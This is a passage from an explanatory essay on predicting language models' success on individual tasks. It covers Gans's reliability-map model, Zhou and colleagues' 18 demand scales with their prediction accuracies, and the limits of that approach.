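At exactly that point, she gains nothing on average by using the AI for everything. If she could see how large an error to expect on each task, Gans's formulas imply that she would use it for about 61% of tasks. Averaged over all tasks, she would then gain 0.34 per task, about a third of what a perfect AI would give her.

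If *q* is 10, using the AI for everything is worth 0.67 per task, and seeing the gaps raises this only to 0.68. A map of a model's reliability is therefore most valuable when the stakes are high or the model is barely good enough. A user with a map also gains a little from every improvement in the AI, whereas a cautious user without one gains nothing if the improvement is too small to persuade her to use it.

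Such a map is easy to draw in theory because every task has a position on the line. A map of real tasks needs some other measure in place of distance.

### Rating questions on 18 scales

Zhou and colleagues use descriptions of what a question requires instead of distance. They posted the method as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study of difficulty concordance.

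Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which is how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ten simple sums need no more mathematical skill than one, but they give more chances to make a mistake. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

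Each scale runs from 0, when a question doesn't need the ability at all, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to solve questions at each higher level, so about one person in a thousand can solve a question at level 4. The rule is rough. To pass the Sally–Anne test, a child must realize that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. The researchers say the test may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most children pass it by about age five. They acknowledge that they haven't yet calibrated the levels against data on people.

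GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using a written description of every level with three examples. Five of the researchers also rated 50 questions on each scale and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where above 0.7 is generally considered good.

The researchers then ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on all the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they used only questions rated no higher on any other scale, so that a failure probably came from the demand they were measuring. They calculated the share of correct answers at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%.

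For example, Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. That estimate comes from 3,785 questions, of which the model got 62% right. If the test repeated its level 5 questions 500 times, the score would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. The choice of questions affects an average score much more than it affects an ability on these scales.

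### From a profile to a prediction

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical problem from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. A simple version of the curve for one scale is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(2 × (demand − ability)))

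where the steepness of 2 is invented for this example. For quantitative reasoning, the demand is 2.5 levels below the model's ability, so its chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁵), or 99%. If the same model's ability were 3, the chance would be 88%, and if it were 1, the chance would be 12%.

OlymMATH Hard is a set of competition problems with demands of around 4 and even 5 on some scales. At a quantitative demand of 5, the formula gives the model a 27% chance of success. Its actual accuracy was 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. The formula overestimates accuracy on both, partly because it uses only one demand.

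Zhou and colleagues made their predictions with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It is trained on one model's results to estimate that model's chance of success from all 18 ratings and the guessing figure. It can account for how these inputs combine, such as a high demand for logical reasoning mattering more when the question is also unusual.

The ratings can also reveal differences that aren't clear from a test's name. The same DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. GPQA requires less reasoning, but it also requires knowledge of the natural and applied sciences, which the mathematics problems don't. Another test, MedCalcBench, is meant to measure medical calculation, but its questions differ mainly in how much searching through information they require. A hospital that chose a model by its MedCalcBench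 score might learn more about how well the model searches through information than about how well it does medical arithmetic.

### How well the predictions did

The table shows how well the random forest separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The ADeLe Team published these AUC values in 2026. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
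|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Babbage-002 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Across all 15 models, with more weight on the accurate ones, the AUC averaged 0.84 for familiar tasks and 0.81 for unfamiliar ones. The average fell to 0.75 when Zhou and colleagues held back whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on unfamiliar tasks and 4 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

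A prediction based only on a model's average accuracy gives every question the same chance of success, so its AUC is 0.5. A stronger baseline was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. It did about as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks (an AUC of 0.79), and much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. A second random forest, which used a numerical summary of the question's words, had an AUC of 0.74 on unfamiliar tasks.

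Some of this success may come from recognizing hard benchmarks rather than hard questions within a benchmark. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on one about dates. Suppose half of all questions come from a benchmark where a model scores 95%, and half from one where it scores 30%. A predictor that knew only which benchmark each question came from would have an AUC of 0.85. It would help someone choose which kinds of work to give the model, but not which answers to check within one kind.

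Risk scores with an AUC of 0.75 are still useful for choosing which answers to check. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 tasks wrong and a reviewer has time to check 300. If the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, checking the 300 riskiest answers would catch about 58% of the errors and miss more than 80. Checking 300 at random would catch about 30%.

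The ADeLe Team argues that several scales can predict more than a single measure. METR's time horizon ranks tasks by how long they take people, which resembles the volume scale. Volume was very predictive in the team's data, but adding the other scales substantially improved the predictions. The team is promoting its own method, but time alone probably doesn't capture the difference between a long chemistry question and a long history question.

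### What this does to the case against human judgment

The demand scales are good evidence that human descriptions of tasks can help predict what a model will do, despite the examples of car washes, ciphers and clocks. People wrote the scales in ordinary language, and most of the demands lower a model's chance of success, as people would expect. When people misjudge what a model can do, the mistake seems to lie largely in how they weight these features.

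The people in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments often reasoned as if an AI had a single ability and each task a single difficulty. The demand scales describe a model by 18 separate abilities, which vary from model to model. The larger models had more knowledge, while the reasoning models were better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. Someone who knew only that a question was hard for people would not know which of these models was likely to fail it.

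It is less clear how much the choice of features matters. Zhou and colleagues report that their scales predicted success better than sorting questions by domain or by a well-known list of learning goals. But the ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of categories is "not that relevant" if researchers then test which ones predict success. If that is right, even fairly ordinary descriptions of tasks might work once researchers have learned their weights from data.

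The study doesn't show that people could make these predictions themselves. The weights come from thousands of marked answers per model, far more than a typical user will check. A random forest can also combine ratings in ways no one would think of or remember.

GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the questions used for the predictions. Its ratings might reflect features that make language models fail but that people would overlook. GPT-4o was also the most predictable of the 15 models, but predictions were about as good when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, so they don't depend on GPT-4o's ratings reflecting its own particular weaknesses. Having people rate a few thousand questions would test more directly whether human descriptions are enough.

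### Showing users what to expect

A program could show users a model's expected accuracy on the task in front of them. Suppose an AI is right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. A user does equal amounts of all three, and on her own she would be right half the time on each. If she knows only that the AI averages 60%, she will accept all its answers and be right 60% of the time. If she sees its accuracy on each task, she will do the grammar herself and be right 67% of the time.

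She might not respond to the display this sensibly, though. Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues moved their beliefs only about half as far as they should have. If people responded to a displayed figure the same way, someone who was 80% confident in the AI and saw 30% would end up at 55%, and would still prefer the AI's answer to her own. People who were more confident in their own ability also relied on the AI less, even when their beliefs about its accuracy were the same. A display that compared the AI with the user might therefore help more than one that showed only the AI's accuracy.

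Two earlier experiments give some reason for optimism, though neither showed people a predicted accuracy. The colored borders in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment and the objects in Bansal and colleagues' game made it easy to connect a visible feature of a task with the AI's results. General advice may be less useful. In the BCG experiment, the group that received a prompting overview covering GPT-4's limitations was the least accurate.

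Gans's model also suggests that a display giving only a noisy estimate of the error on each task would be more useful than no map of those errors but less useful than a perfect one. Predictions with an AUC of 0.75 would be a noisy map.

Software can also use the predictions without showing them to anyone. Zhou and colleagues suggest sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or to a person if no model is likely enough. They also support declining questions that are beyond a model's ability, citing *PredictaBoard*, a 2025 benchmark of how predictable models' scores are. The same ratings can reduce the number of questions needed to test a model. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a small set.

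### New models and new kinds of task

Each random forest learns from one model's results, so a new version of the model needs a new set of results. The question ratings can be reused, and training the random forest takes about four seconds on a laptop, but running the new model on thousands of questions takes much longer. If a company updates its model without notice, the old profile can suddenly become wrong. Changing the harness could have the same effect, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

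Stronger models are also harder to profile because they make fewer mistakes. The best model in the study, o1 from December 2024, got 84% of the questions right. If a 2026 model got 98% right, there would be only about 320 failures to learn from, or about five per task. The battery also has few good questions at level 5 or above, so some estimated abilities are beyond the levels the researchers could test properly. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the scales.

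Predictions get worse on new benchmarks because the benchmarks can combine demands in ways that the random forest hasn't seen. Zhou and colleagues think that a more varied set of questions would make predictions for new tasks as accurate as for familiar ones, but they haven't yet shown this.

The questions were also more clear-cut than most work. The researchers used only questions with a right answer that a computer could check, and left out tasks that required long answers. They started with 21,996 questions and removed more than a quarter, mostly because the question seemed flawed or two AI graders didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered it correctly. A lawyer's request to make a clause "a bit firmer" would not have qualified. The scales also don't cover images or robots, so the engineer can't yet use them for her pressure gauge.

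Some of the failures described earlier may depend on features that the scales don't measure. Decoding a cipher with a shift of 2 takes the same steps as decoding one with a shift of 13, so atypicality is probably the only scale that could separate them. Two prompts whose layouts differ only by a pair of colons should get the same ratings on every scale, so the method would predict the same result for both, even though LLaMA-2-7B scored 4% with the colons and 83% without them.
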